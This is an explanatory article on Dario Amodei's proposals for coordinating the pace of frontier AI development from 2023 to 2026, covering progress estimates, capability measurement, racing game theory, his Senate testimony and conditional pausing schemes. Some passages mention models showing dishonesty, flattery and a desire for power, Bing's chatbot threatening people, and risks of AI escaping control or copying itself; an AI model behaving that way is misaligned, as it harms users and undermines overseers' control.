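# Dario Amodei's call for global coordination on the pace of AI progress, 2023 to 2026, and what it would require

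## Why the speed of AI progress is a coordination problem

Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic is one of the few frontier companies, which build the most capable AI models of their time (frontier models). Since September 2026, Amodei has been asking governments and frontier companies to agree on limits to how fast AI capabilities advance. Capabilities are what a model can do, as distinct from how safely it does it. He worries that they have begun to advance faster than the work of making models safe.

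In 2023, Amodei said only that a slowdown might become necessary and that he would support one decided jointly or by governments. His explicit plan came in September 2026, and Chen (2026) reported it on the 12th in *Anthropic's CEO proposes a three-step plan to curb AI development*. Amodei's essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), lists global coordination as the third step, after outside evaluators inside the companies and an agreement among companies in democracies. He also writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak to teach anyone much about the dangers of strong ones.

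Amodei could slow Anthropic down without anyone else's agreement. He asks for an agreement because a company that slows down alone may achieve little except falling behind its competitors. How true that is depends partly on what drives AI progress.

### What makes capabilities rise

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, three inputs drive frontier AI: compute, algorithmic advances and data. Compute means the chips, or the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) they perform. The compute used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. Algorithmic advances are better methods that let developers reach the same capability with less compute. For example, OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 does better on a range of tests.

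Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast AI methods improve. To isolate the effect of compute, they started with families of models that a developer had trained at several sizes with one recipe. They fitted C = k log F + b, where C is capability, F is training compute and b is the quality of the methods, including better data. The slope k was 0.168, and b rose by about 0.297 a year among the best models. The compute needed for a given capability therefore falls each year by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or roughly six. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations this year would take under 2 × 10^25 next year and about 3 × 10^24 the year after.

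The figure of six is too uncertain to rely on heavily. Only three model families had enough data, all of them Meta's LLaMA models, and their results range from 1 (no gain) to 50. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16 to 60 times a year by fitting a line through the models that use compute most efficiently, while *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses an older figure of about three.

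Still, the central estimate implies that freezing training compute alone, which is the simplest plan, would remove a little under half of the progress. Ho and colleagues calculate that capabilities would keep rising by about 0.3 of their units a year, down from 0.55. A freeze might remove somewhat more than that, because developers held at today's scale would miss some improvements in method. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many such improvements help only in large training runs. His illustration, with made-up numbers, is a technique that cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 operations and by a factor of 4 at 10^25.

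A limit on the size of training runs also has to be low enough to cover the models that developers train. An Anthropic co-founder disclosed in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). A rule that applied only above 10^26 operations would not have covered those models.

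The newest driver of AI progress is AI itself. AI models increasingly do the research and engineering needed to find better methods, and a better model can then speed up the search for the next improvement. When AI systems do much of the work of building their more capable successors, the process is called recursive self-improvement. Amodei writes that this is the main reason AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026. The evaluation group METR has since examined the effect from inside Anthropic, in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

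### Pacing, pausing and stopping

*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists three meanings of "slowing down": lowering the general speed of progress, for instance by cutting funding; moving people and money from riskier work to other work; and halting a category of work until there is strong confidence that it is safe.

Amodei wants to pace AI progress, which means limiting how fast capabilities advance while training and research continue. He does not want a pause, which would halt some or all frontier training for a time, or a permanent stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he added that Anthropic would stop if it ever concluded that building AI safely was impossible.

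A pacing agreement asks for less than a pause, but it is in one respect harder to write down. A pause is simple to state because frontier training is either running or it isn't. Under a pacing agreement, companies keep training models whether or not they comply, so identifying violations requires some way to measure how fast each company is progressing.

### How anyone can tell the speed

The closest thing to a public measure of the speed of AI progress is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI. It combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one scale, because any single benchmark stops distinguishing the best models within months or a few years, once they score near the top. The method, which Ho and colleagues describe, gives every model a capability C and every benchmark a difficulty D, and fits them together so that a model's predicted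 score is σ(α(C − D)). This is an S-shaped curve on which the score is 50% when capability equals difficulty, and α sets how steeply it climbs. Because many models have taken overlapping sets of tests, the index can compare two models that have no test in common. Its units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the differences between models' scores are meaningful.

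Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the top score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without that ability had been improving by 6 points a year.

At 14 points a year, one point is worth about 26 days, so gaps between rivals convert into time. In Epoch's data Anthropic's best model, Claude Fable 5, stood at 162.5 and OpenAI's best, GPT-5.5 Pro, at 161.7. That is about three weeks, and well inside the margin of error of either score. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 157.3, between four and five months behind. Had Anthropic alone stopped for six months that summer while everyone else kept to the trend, it would have come back to find OpenAI far ahead and Moonshot probably past it as well. (Everyone else might not have kept to the trend,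 since followers learn a good deal from leaders.)

The index is a rather blunt tool for policing an agreement. Ho and colleagues simulated a sudden doubling in the rate of progress and found that their method detects it within two to three months. By the third month, the extra progress would be about 3.5 points on Epoch's scale. When they simulated no acceleration, the method still raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average, and they recommend it only as a prompt for further investigation. The index also covers only models that outsiders can test. Anthropic's December disclosures included three unreleased internal models, the latest of them well ahead of any model the company had released.

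A high score is also an imperfect guide to useful work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on Epoch's own work tasks, and none met the standard Epoch sets for an employee, including the two at the top of the index. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models for METR and found, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities that matter most for recursive self-improvement are getting harder to measure as they grow.

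On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a different gauge, pretraining loss. Pretraining, the first stage of training, teaches a model to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Pachocki proposed that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and that they not cross each limit until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour to an agreed standard. Anthropic's chief science officer replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the idea but objected that loss leaves out the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which models learn from rewards to solve problems and write code.

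The omission is large. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), a Chinese news report on the exchange, describes two more of Kaplan's concerns. A company could deliberately worsen its loss figure at almost no cost and without weakening the model. It could also put its effort into reinforcement learning, where Kaplan thinks the risk of models drifting from human intentions is greater.

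Limits on inputs, rather than results, are hard to define. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes to publish how it divides its compute, how much of its AI research AI performs, and how well people oversee its AI agents. But someone has to decide which compute counts as capabilities work. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) observe that the rule hardest to game would count everything an AI company does. They prefer a narrower rule that leaves room for safety research and outside access to models, and they would rather count some harmless work by mistake than miss real capabilities work.

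### Two developers, one choice

Suppose there are two developers, A and B, and each chooses to race or pace. The numbers below are their payoffs, which include everything a developer cares about, from revenue to avoiding a disaster. A's payoff comes first.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B paces, A gets 3 by pacing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by pacing and 1 by racing. Racing is better by one point either way, so A races. B reasons the same way, so both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by pacing. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Trust doesn't help, because A does better by racing even when it is certain that B will pace as promised.

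A penalty for racing can make pacing the better choice whatever the other developer does. The penalty has to exceed one point if inspectors catch every breach, two points if they catch half, and ten if they catch one in ten. Weaker inspection therefore requires harsher penalties, which are harder to get anyone to agree to.

Now suppose the lone racer gets 2 instead of 4, because a disaster caused by its own model would hurt it too. If B paces, A now prefers to pace as well (3 against 2). If B races, A still prefers to race (1 against 0). Both pacing is stable, but unfortunately both racing is stable too, so A needs assurance that B will pace. If A thinks B will pace with probability p, pacing is worth 3p to A and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so A should pace whenever p is above one half.

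Grace argued in 2022 that people too readily picture coordination on AI as a prisoner's dilemma. At the opposite extreme, she noted, the whole world coordinates on eating barely any sand, and this takes no treaty because almost nobody wants to eat it. If every developer believed that a certain kind of system would probably ruin whoever built it, restraint would require little else.

A great deal therefore depends on whether the lone racer gets 4 or 2, and people who know the industry disagree. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, gives reasons to expect 4. He says the companies are in an outright race for market share and investors' cash, and that Anthropic, which he thinks is winning, is preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei accepts that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom, but his case for pacing fits 2 better, because he thinks badly controlled AI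 agents could soon do damage across the whole internet, which no developer could escape.

The developers may also disagree about the number. If A believes it is 4 and B believes it is 2, A will race regardless, and B can work that out and will race too. One confident sceptic is therefore enough to undo an agreement that relies on assurance alone. More developers make pacing harder to sustain, too. Suppose a single racer spoils the result for everybody and each developer is 90% likely to pace, independently of the rest. With six other developers, the chance that all of them pace is 53%, just enough for a seventh to join in, but with seven others it is 48%, and the eighth should race.

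Any real agreement probably faces some developers of each kind, so it needs penalties as well as assurance. Both require someone to be able to tell who is racing. A proposal to pace AI therefore has to answer four questions. Who has to slow down, given that any developer left out could race ahead alone? How is the pace of progress measured, given that developers can shift to work the measure doesn't cover? How is compliance checked, including for models a company hasn't released? What happens if a developer breaks the agreement?

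## What Amodei said about slowing down, from 2023 to mid-2026

Amodei and Anthropic began writing publicly about the pace of AI in early 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. They treated a slowdown as something the world might need later, once models became dangerous, while other people wanted one immediately.

### "Core Views" and the pause letter

Anthropic set out its position in *Core views on AI safety* on 8 March 2023. Nobody knew how hard it would be to make advanced AI safe, so the company described three scenarios. In the optimistic scenario, existing methods are largely good enough. In the intermediate one, a catastrophe is plausible but a large research effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, safety is essentially unsolvable and nobody should build very advanced AI.

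If the pessimistic scenario proved true, Anthropic would collect the evidence and "sound the alarm" so that the world's institutions could act together to prevent dangerous AI. In a "near-pessimistic" scenario, they might instead work together on safety research and halt AI progress in the meantime. Anthropic warned that the signs might be sudden and hard to spot, so people should always act as though they might be in such a scenario until they had enough evidence otherwise.

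Taken literally, that standard is demanding, because it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead. But Anthropic didn't say how to recognise when to halt, who would halt, or how they would get everyone else to join. It said it might prefer a transition that took centuries, but that it had to prepare for the outcomes it expected. It also promised that it would soon commit to building models beyond a certain level of capability only if it could meet safety standards, and it did so that September with its responsible scaling policy.

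Anthropic had already tried holding back alone, on a small scale, when it trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. The delay may have kept Anthropic from speeding up the race, but other developers had narrowed the gap between Claude and the best public models by the time Anthropic began to deploy it.

Two weeks after "Core Views", the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter asking all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signers wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers. If the companies didn't agree quickly, the signers wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the six months, the labs and outside experts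 would write shared safety protocols for independent experts to audit.

Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known researchers in the field, signed the letter. Amodei did not, and neither did Sam Altman of OpenAI or Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory.

Hassabis later gave his reasons in an interview. He said a pause needs the whole world, including China, but only the people who signed would have stopped. He also asked who would have monitored it. And he thought a pause could make things worse. If chips and data centres kept improving during a ten-year moratorium, he said, a talented programmer at home might have the computing power of a data centre when it ended. The world would then depend on random actors, whereas the leading developers of 2023 were few and knew each other.

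His first two objections are hard to answer. The signers wanted a verifiable pause but named nobody to verify it. The argument about chips, however, depends on how long the pause lasts. At the rate Amodei gave the Senate that summer, with speed doubling every one to two years, chips would become 32 to about 1,000 times faster in ten years, but only 1.2 to 1.4 times faster in six months. The six-month gain would hardly have put a frontier model within a hobbyist's reach.

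In May, Amodei and Hassabis did sign a one-sentence statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement didn't commit anyone to any specific action. At a conference on 10 July, Amodei put the chance that AI "will go wrong" at perhaps 10% or 20% (Oreskovic, 2023, *A.I. could become too independent for us to control*). He also advised people there not to "freak out" about the long-term risks, which he said were "not going to happen tomorrow".

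### The Senate testimony of July 2023

Amodei gave his fullest account of policy that year on 25 July, to a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. Near the start of his prepared statement, *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), he asked why anyone should build AI if the risks are so severe. He answered that its benefits could be profound, that work on powerful AI often produces the means of making it safe, and that if the United States gave it up, the power and the risks would pass to "adversaries who do not share our values".

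The last of those answers is an argument against quitting, which is different from slowing down. A country can slow down by less than its lead and still be ahead, whereas quitting would lose the whole lead. Amodei thought in 2023 that the United States was substantially ahead of China, so by his own account it had some room to slow down. His recommendations to the senators were largely about creating more of that room.

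#### The arithmetic of pace

Amodei told the senators that the most important thing to understand about AI was how fast it was moving. As a rough measure of an AI system's power, he multiplied the number of chips used to train it, the speed of those chips and the effectiveness of the algorithms. He gave a growth rate for each. Chip speed doubles every one to two years, so it grows by a factor of about 1.4 to 2 per year.

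| Growth per year | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips per model | 2 | 5 |
| Speed of each chip | 1.4 | 2 |
| Effectiveness of algorithms | 2 | 2 |
| **All three multiplied** | **about 6** | **20** |

Researchers often call the product effective compute, the compute that a developer would need to get the same result with the old methods. Amodei wanted Congress to make policy for the technology as it would be in two to three years. Effective compute would grow 32-fold in two years at the low rate and 8,000-fold in three years at the high rate. For comparison, Anthropic attributed most of the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-3 to about 250 times more compute.

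His figures for compute alone (the first two rows) multiply to growth of 2.8 to 10 times a year. Anthropic's other estimates from 2023 fall inside that range. In March it guessed that the compute used for the largest models would grow about 1,000-fold in five years, or fourfold a year. In November, *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit* (2023) gave the figure as eightfold a year.

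The same numbers can be used to estimate how much a government could slow AI by controlling chips. Algorithms supplied one doubling a year and chips supplied between 1.5 and 3.3, so freezing the number and speed of chips would have removed roughly 60% to 77% of the growth. By the later estimates of Ho and colleagues, the same freeze would remove a little under half. If those estimates are right, policies that target chips have less effect on the pace of AI than they seemed to have in 2023.

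#### What he asked Congress to do

Amodei stressed biological danger most. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether AI could help people misuse biology to cause large-scale harm. They found that 2023 models could supply some of the expertise such people lacked, though incompletely and unreliably. Extrapolating two to three years ahead, Amodei saw a substantial risk that models would supply all of it without safeguards.

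The first of his three recommendations was to secure the supply chain, from chipmaking machines to chips to the trained models on company servers. A trained model is a file that a thief can copy, so he wanted frontier companies to meet strict cybersecurity standards.

The second was a testing and auditing regime. Amodei said new models should have to pass safety tests during development and before release, with priority given to national security risks. The tests could also measure whether an AI system could escape human control. He wanted them at regular checkpoints during training, so that developers would find a dangerous capability before training went too far. A few days earlier, seven companies, including Anthropic, had promised the White House to do some testing of this kind. Amodei suggested that Congress could go further by making tests mandatory for all models and allowing deployment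 only if a model passed.

Amodei saw "a real possibility" that strict standards would cause "a substantial slowdown in AI development", because AI systems were hard to control even for developers who made safety a priority. He added that this "may be a necessary outcome", but that ideally the standards would instead speed up safety work, as companies raced to be the first able to deploy the next generation of systems safely.

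A rule like that slows development without setting a speed. A company has to wait until it can show its model is safe, and can then go ahead at once. Nobody needs to measure how fast capabilities are rising, which avoids one of the main difficulties with a pacing agreement. But the rule works only as well as the tests. Amodei's third recommendation was to fund research on measurement, because the science of testing AI was in its infancy and it was hard to find all of a model's bad behaviours without first releasing it widely. With such poor tests, a strict rule could easily block harmless models or let dangerous ones through.

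He thought the recommendations reinforced one another, because controlling the supply chain would give America enough "breathing room" to impose strict standards on its own companies without losing its lead. His plan was for the United States to slow its rivals down first, without asking them to agree to anything, and then use some of that advantage to be more cautious at home.

The official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), also contains the witnesses' spoken testimony. In his spoken opening statement, Amodei left out the remark about a slowdown and asked only for tests before release, not during development. Unlike the other two witnesses, Bengio and Russell, he did not bring up international coordination in his opening statement. Bengio wanted coordinated national and international regulation, with licences for developers, and proposed research on countermeasures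 to rogue AI in secure laboratories under multilateral oversight. Russell supported an international coordinating body.

### The August 2023 interview

Amodei went further two weeks later, in an 8 August interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel titled *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*. Anthropic believed that it had to work with frontier models to do useful safety research. Patel asked how it could afford to keep up in two to three years, when much larger companies might be spending $10 billion on a single training run.

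Amodei said Anthropic could either fall behind and study weaker models, which he thought would teach it much less, or find a way to stay at the frontier and accept the trade-offs, which he considered positive on balance. He also thought that training runs of that size might coincide with a real chance of serious danger, probably from misuse first, and that this might lead to "unilateral or multilateral or government enforced decisions" to scale more slowly than was possible. He said Anthropic supported such decisions, and that he hoped they would happen because Anthropic then wouldn't face such a hard trade-off.

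This was the closest he came in 2023 to asking for coordination. A limit that applied to everyone would spare Anthropic the choice between dropping out of the race and adding to it. However, he listed unilateral decisions beside joint and compulsory ones as though they were much the same, even though only joint or compulsory decisions solve the problem he had just described.

He was vaguer still about institutions. When Patel asked who would control superhuman models, Amodei said he expected "some kind of government or assembly of government bodies" to be heavily involved. He didn't want to hand a model to the United Nations or to whoever happened to hold office. He wanted a "politically legitimate process" with a role for the people who build the technology, elected authorities and everyone it affects. Pressed on what that would look like, he said it was very hard to know in advance and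 that people should experiment while the technology was weaker. His answer was about who should control very powerful AI, not how fast anyone should build it, so it only loosely supports the idea that he wanted an agreement on pace.

Amodei said he didn't really have a sense of how China thought about advanced AI and its safety, but he worried that people were too quick to assume its leaders would hold AI back for the sake of stability. He said they might do that with consumer products in the short term, but if they came to see AI as a source of national power, they would at least try to do whatever worked best.

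### From "not possible" to "slight moderation"

By 2025 Amodei sounded much more doubtful that a slowdown could happen. In a podcast interview that August, John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, suggested to him that the bigger risk might be slowing AI down and losing its benefits. Amodei replied that he was not at all an advocate of stopping or pausing the technology. He thought doing so was "just not possible", because America's adversaries would carry on and so much money was at stake. He said that even when he made more modest proposals, he had "many trillions of dollars of capital lined up against me".

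That is hard to reconcile with "Core Views", which said in 2023 that Anthropic's plan for the worst scenarios was to raise the alarm so that the world could prevent dangerous AI, or halt progress while safety research caught up. If a pause is impossible, the alarm achieves nothing. The two positions are compatible only if strong enough evidence could make a pause possible, but in the Collison interview Amodei stressed how little was possible.

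Amodei made his fullest argument against slowing down in *The Adolescence of Technology*, published on 26 January 2026. He called the idea of stopping "or even substantially slowing" AI "fundamentally untenable". Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings.

Amodei argued that the recipe for powerful AI is simple, essentially the right data and enough computation, so if one company held back, others would build the technology nearly as fast. If all the companies in democratic countries slowed down, by agreement or by law, authoritarian countries would keep going, because AI was worth too much to them economically and militarily and nobody had a meaningful way to enforce a deal. He therefore couldn't see how anyone would persuade them to stop.

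These claims are not equally strong. As Amodei goes on to say, a law that binds every company in a country can deal with the rivalry between them. The case against substantial slowing therefore rests mainly on the authoritarian countries, and on his prediction of how governments would behave in a situation that none has faced. Elsewhere in the essay he criticises people who treat "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" as proof that AI will turn against humanity. His argument about states is also a conceptual argument about incentives. It may well be right, but it deserves the same caution, particularly since a serious accident could change what governments want.

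He thought "a slight moderation" was feasible. Democracies would deny authoritarian countries advanced chips and the equipment to make them, slowing those countries down for a few years. Democracies could "spend" that buffer on building AI more carefully, while industry standards and regulation kept the race between their own companies in check. This plan elaborates on the "breathing room" of 2023. *On the Adolescence of Technology*, a critical reply, describes the current path as likely to kill everyone and expresses dismay that the head of the supposedly responsible company offered so little.

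Amodei thought there was "a decent chance" that much more significant action would eventually be justified. That would require stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than existed in January, and enough detail about the danger to write rules that addressed it. Until then he favoured limited rules, starting with laws that make companies disclose their safety practices.

### The power to block unsafe models

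By June 2026, five months later, Amodei had decided that disclosure was no longer enough. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he pointed to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose abilities had shown that frontier AI posed real risks to cybersecurity. He expected biological risks to follow, perhaps soon, and thought serious risks from AI acting on its own might come not long after. In 2023 he had predicted that such dangers would appear within two to three years. His timing was roughly right, but the first serious problem was hacking, not biology as he had expected.

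He now wanted the United States to regulate frontier AI somewhat as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Qualified third parties would have to test every model above some compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three arrive sooner. If a model posed unacceptable risks, the government could block its deployment. Amodei wanted to limit this power to the four risks and add protections against political favouritism.

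He wrote that he hadn't asked for this before because, in 2023 and 2024, it was unclear what form the risks would take or how to test for them. He argued that detailed legislation then would probably have imposed pointless requirements and missed the real dangers. Anthropic had concluded that the right approach "at that time was transparency", and in 2025 it supported disclosure laws in California and New York.

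That explanation is reasonable, but it leaves out his July 2023 Senate testimony, in which he said Congress could make tests mandatory and forbid the deployment of models that failed. His June 2026 proposal looks more like that testimony than like the disclosure laws he supported in between. It was weaker in one respect, because the power he described applied to deployment, while in 2023 he had also wanted checks during training so that developers could deal with a danger before going further. If deployment means release to customers, a company could still use a blocked model internally to build the next one. A rule with that gap might protect the public from a particular model without doing much to slow recursive self-improvement.

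He also proposed that democracies form a coalition whose members would share chips, deny them to adversaries and adopt compatible safety rules. Countries that were "less naturally aligned" could join if they met its standards, and ideally the whole world would. This is a form of international coordination, but it aimed to put outsiders at such a disadvantage that they would want to join. He did not propose that the coalition negotiate a common pace of AI progress with them.

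He also warned that the most powerful systems might become more like weaponizable nuclear material than aeroplanes, "perhaps relatively soon", and might then need more aggressive measures. He didn't say what those would be. Nor did he call in the essay for slowing all frontier AI development.

### Was 2023 a call for coordination?

In 2023 Amodei called for coordination on the pace of AI only in a weak sense. He asked for safety standards and accepted that they might slow AI down. He also said that Anthropic would support a joint or compulsory decision to scale more slowly, and he hoped for one. But he didn't propose such a decision or ask other companies to meet and agree on one.

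The testing regime Amodei described to the Senate covered much, but not all, of the four questions that a pacing proposal has to answer. American companies whose models couldn't pass the tests would have to slow down. Auditors would check compliance, and a law could keep a failing model off the market. But the regime included no measure of pace, and it dealt with foreign developers only by keeping chips from them. Amodei supported multilateral limits, which would have included those developers, but he gave no details.

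In September 2026, Amodei defended his view that slowing down had made little sense in 2023. He asked what anyone would have done with the extra time, since models couldn't yet act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. He compared studying alignment in those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

This is consistent with what he said about timing in 2023. He didn't sign the pause letter, and the slowdown he talked about that summer would have come later, when models were more dangerous. Anthropic had already given the reason in March 2023, when it argued that many of the most serious safety problems might arise only in systems close to human level, and that researchers could hardly make progress on them without such systems.

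The comparison with bacteria goes too far, though, because Amodei seems to have expected to learn quite a lot from the models of the day, even if he would learn more from later ones. The same essay listed dishonesty, flattery and a stated desire for power among the behaviours that existing models already showed. In August 2023 Amodei told Patel that developers were "not very good at controlling" their existing systems. His best example was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had threatened people. He hoped that researchers would get better over the next two to three years at telling when models were good or bad.

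His question also leaves out everyone except researchers. Alignment researchers may learn less from a year with weak models than from a year with strong ones, but legislators and diplomats don't need strong models to set up a testing agency or work out how to verify a treaty. In June 2026 Amodei complained that Congress can take several years to act and that even the encouraging early steps were at least a year behind the technology. Extra time in 2023 would have helped with that delay if governments had used it. It's doubtful that they would have, since he also recalls that most policymakers then saw AI as a fairly ordinary technology.

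Amodei always held that if democracies gave AI up, authoritarian states would get ahead, and that restricting chips would give democracies time to be careful. The biggest change was in his evidence. In 2023 he was extrapolating from models that were mostly harmless, and by September 2026 he could point to dangerous behaviour that had already happened. Because models had improved, he could also say what to do with more time.

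Between January and September 2026, Amodei's language changed more than the amount of slowing he wanted. In January he called substantial slowing "untenable", but he hoped to hold authoritarian countries back by "a few years" and use some of that time to be more cautious. In September he wrote that companies "must slow the pace" and that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. That year or two might fit within the few years he had described in January. He had also not become much more hopeful about authoritarian governments. In January he could see no way to enforce an agreement with them, and in September he asked democracies to attempt one "to the extent this is possible".

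## Conditional pauses: the 2023 scaling policy and the coordinated pausing scheme

In September 2023, two documents set out rules for pausing AI development only if a model proved dangerous. Anthropic's responsible scaling policy applied only to Anthropic. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, proposed a scheme in which the discovery of a dangerous model at one company could lead all its competitors to pause as well.

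### Anthropic's if-then rule

Amodei presented the policy to governments on 1 November 2023 at Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. He began by saying that developers can foresee that more compute will make models better in general, but not when a model will acquire a particular skill, such as the ability to help build a biological weapon. He compared this to a car industry in which any new car model might spontaneously sprout a rocket boost.

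In its 2023 scaling policy, Anthropic promised that if a model showed certain dangerous capabilities, the company would not deploy it or train more powerful models until certain safeguards were in place. The policy sorts models into AI safety levels (ASL), based loosely on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous pathogens.

| Level | What the model can do | What Anthropic must have in place |
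|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Nothing that risks a catastrophe (a chess program, for example) | Nothing |
| ASL-2 | Gives early signs of dangerous skills, too unreliable to be useful (Claude 2) | The best practices of 2023, including protection against opportunistic thieves |
| ASL-3 | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, or shows early signs of acting and copying itself autonomously | Security that keeps out criminals and makes theft expensive even for states; a public version that gives experts no dangerous help however they try |
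| ASL-4 | Is the world's main source of some serious security threat, or acts autonomously at a near-human level | Undefined in 2023; probably a detailed understanding of the model's inner workings |

The policy, which Anthropic (2023) put into effect on 19 September, treats possessing a model and using it as separate risks. It required Anthropic to have the security measures in place before training an ASL-3 model any further, and the protections against misuse in place before anyone, including its own staff, used the model.

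Anthropic planned to test a model each time its effective compute grew fourfold, even during training, and every three months to catch later improvements. It wanted the tests to trigger early, with a sixfold safety margin. Suppose danger begins at 600 units of effective compute, so the test should trigger at 100. In the worst case, Anthropic tests a model at 99 units, finds nothing and tests again at 396. By then the model has passed the trigger but is only two-thirds of the way to the danger point.

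That calculation required Anthropic to know roughly where the danger point was, and it didn't. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that it hadn't designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold margin, and that its methods couldn't predict such margins with confidence. It dropped the figure. It also extended the three-month interval to six months because the shorter deadline had led to rushed testing.

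When a test triggered, Anthropic would first check whether the next level's security was ready. If so, it would put that security in place and continue training. If not, it would stop and investigate. After a false alarm, it would write better tests and amend the policy before resuming. If the alarm was real, training would stay paused until the safeguards were ready. If the model had already passed the danger point, Anthropic would restrict access to it and consider deleting it. The company also promised to manage its finances so it could afford a pause.

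All enforcement was internal. A designated officer reported to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a panel with no financial stake in Anthropic. The board could amend the policy after consulting the trust. Amodei told the summit that stronger accountability would be necessary as the risks grew. He called such policies a prototype for regulation, not a substitute for it. He hoped for a "race to the top" in which companies improved on one another's policies and governments turned the best parts into testing and auditing regimes.

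### Five steps and four versions

Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing* (2023), proposed that a failed test should affect more than the company that ran it. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outside testers evaluate frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it, along with similar models.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and stop work on similar models too.
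4. The first developer contains the model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards, preferably under a third party's supervision.
5. Work resumes when the model meets a safety threshold, which could be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

During the pause, developers would also restrict access to similar models already in use and stop publishing related research. They would have to keep frontier models from being downloadable from the start, since they couldn't recall downloaded copies.

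Alaga and Schuett don't specify how dangerous a model has to be to fail, or which other models count as similar. If "similar" is defined narrowly, nearly every competitor could carry on, but if it is defined broadly, a problem peculiar to one company's model could stop the whole industry.

The four versions of the scheme differ mainly in who has authority over the pause.

| Version | Who triggers a pause | Who must obey | Who decides when to resume |
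|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | A developer that publishes a bad result, and the public pressure that follows | Nobody | Each developer for itself |
| Agreement | A developer whose model fails an outside test, by notifying the others | Everyone who signed, under threat of contractual penalties | The developers together |
| Shared auditor | The auditor, which tests all its clients' models | Every client | The auditor |
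| Law | A regulator, after a developer reports a failed audit | Developers within the law's reach | The regulator, on the auditor's advice |

Alaga and Schuett consider the voluntary version the weakest. A contract is better, but a developer could still break it and pay the penalty. They find the shared auditor especially promising because it would apply the same tests to everyone and developers might accept it. They eventually want a law, but even in that version they describe the regulator as "asking" the other developers to suspend similar work, so a legislator would have to decide whether developers must comply.

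"Coordinated Pausing" also describes how companies could abuse the scheme. A leading company might dishonestly trigger a pause to hold back its rivals, or one that was behind might do so to catch up. If developers kept improving their methods during a pause, capabilities could jump when it ended.

"Coordinated Pausing" argued that fears of China catching up were overblown, for three reasons: pauses would be short, American export controls limited China's supply of chips, and Chinese companies had less incentive to build frontier models because they feared the Communist Party's reaction. The last reason looks much weaker now. By the summer of 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot was so close behind the leaders that even a short pause would have let it close much of the gap.

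### One dangerous model under both rules

Suppose a company finds that its new model could substantially help an amateur make a biological weapon, while four competitors are training similar models.

If Anthropic makes the discovery and its ASL-3 security is ready, nobody stops training. Anthropic applies the security measures and delays deployment until the model passes expert testing. If the security isn't ready, Anthropic stops training while its four competitors continue. If a competitor makes the discovery, Anthropic's policy doesn't require it to act until one of its own models fails a test.

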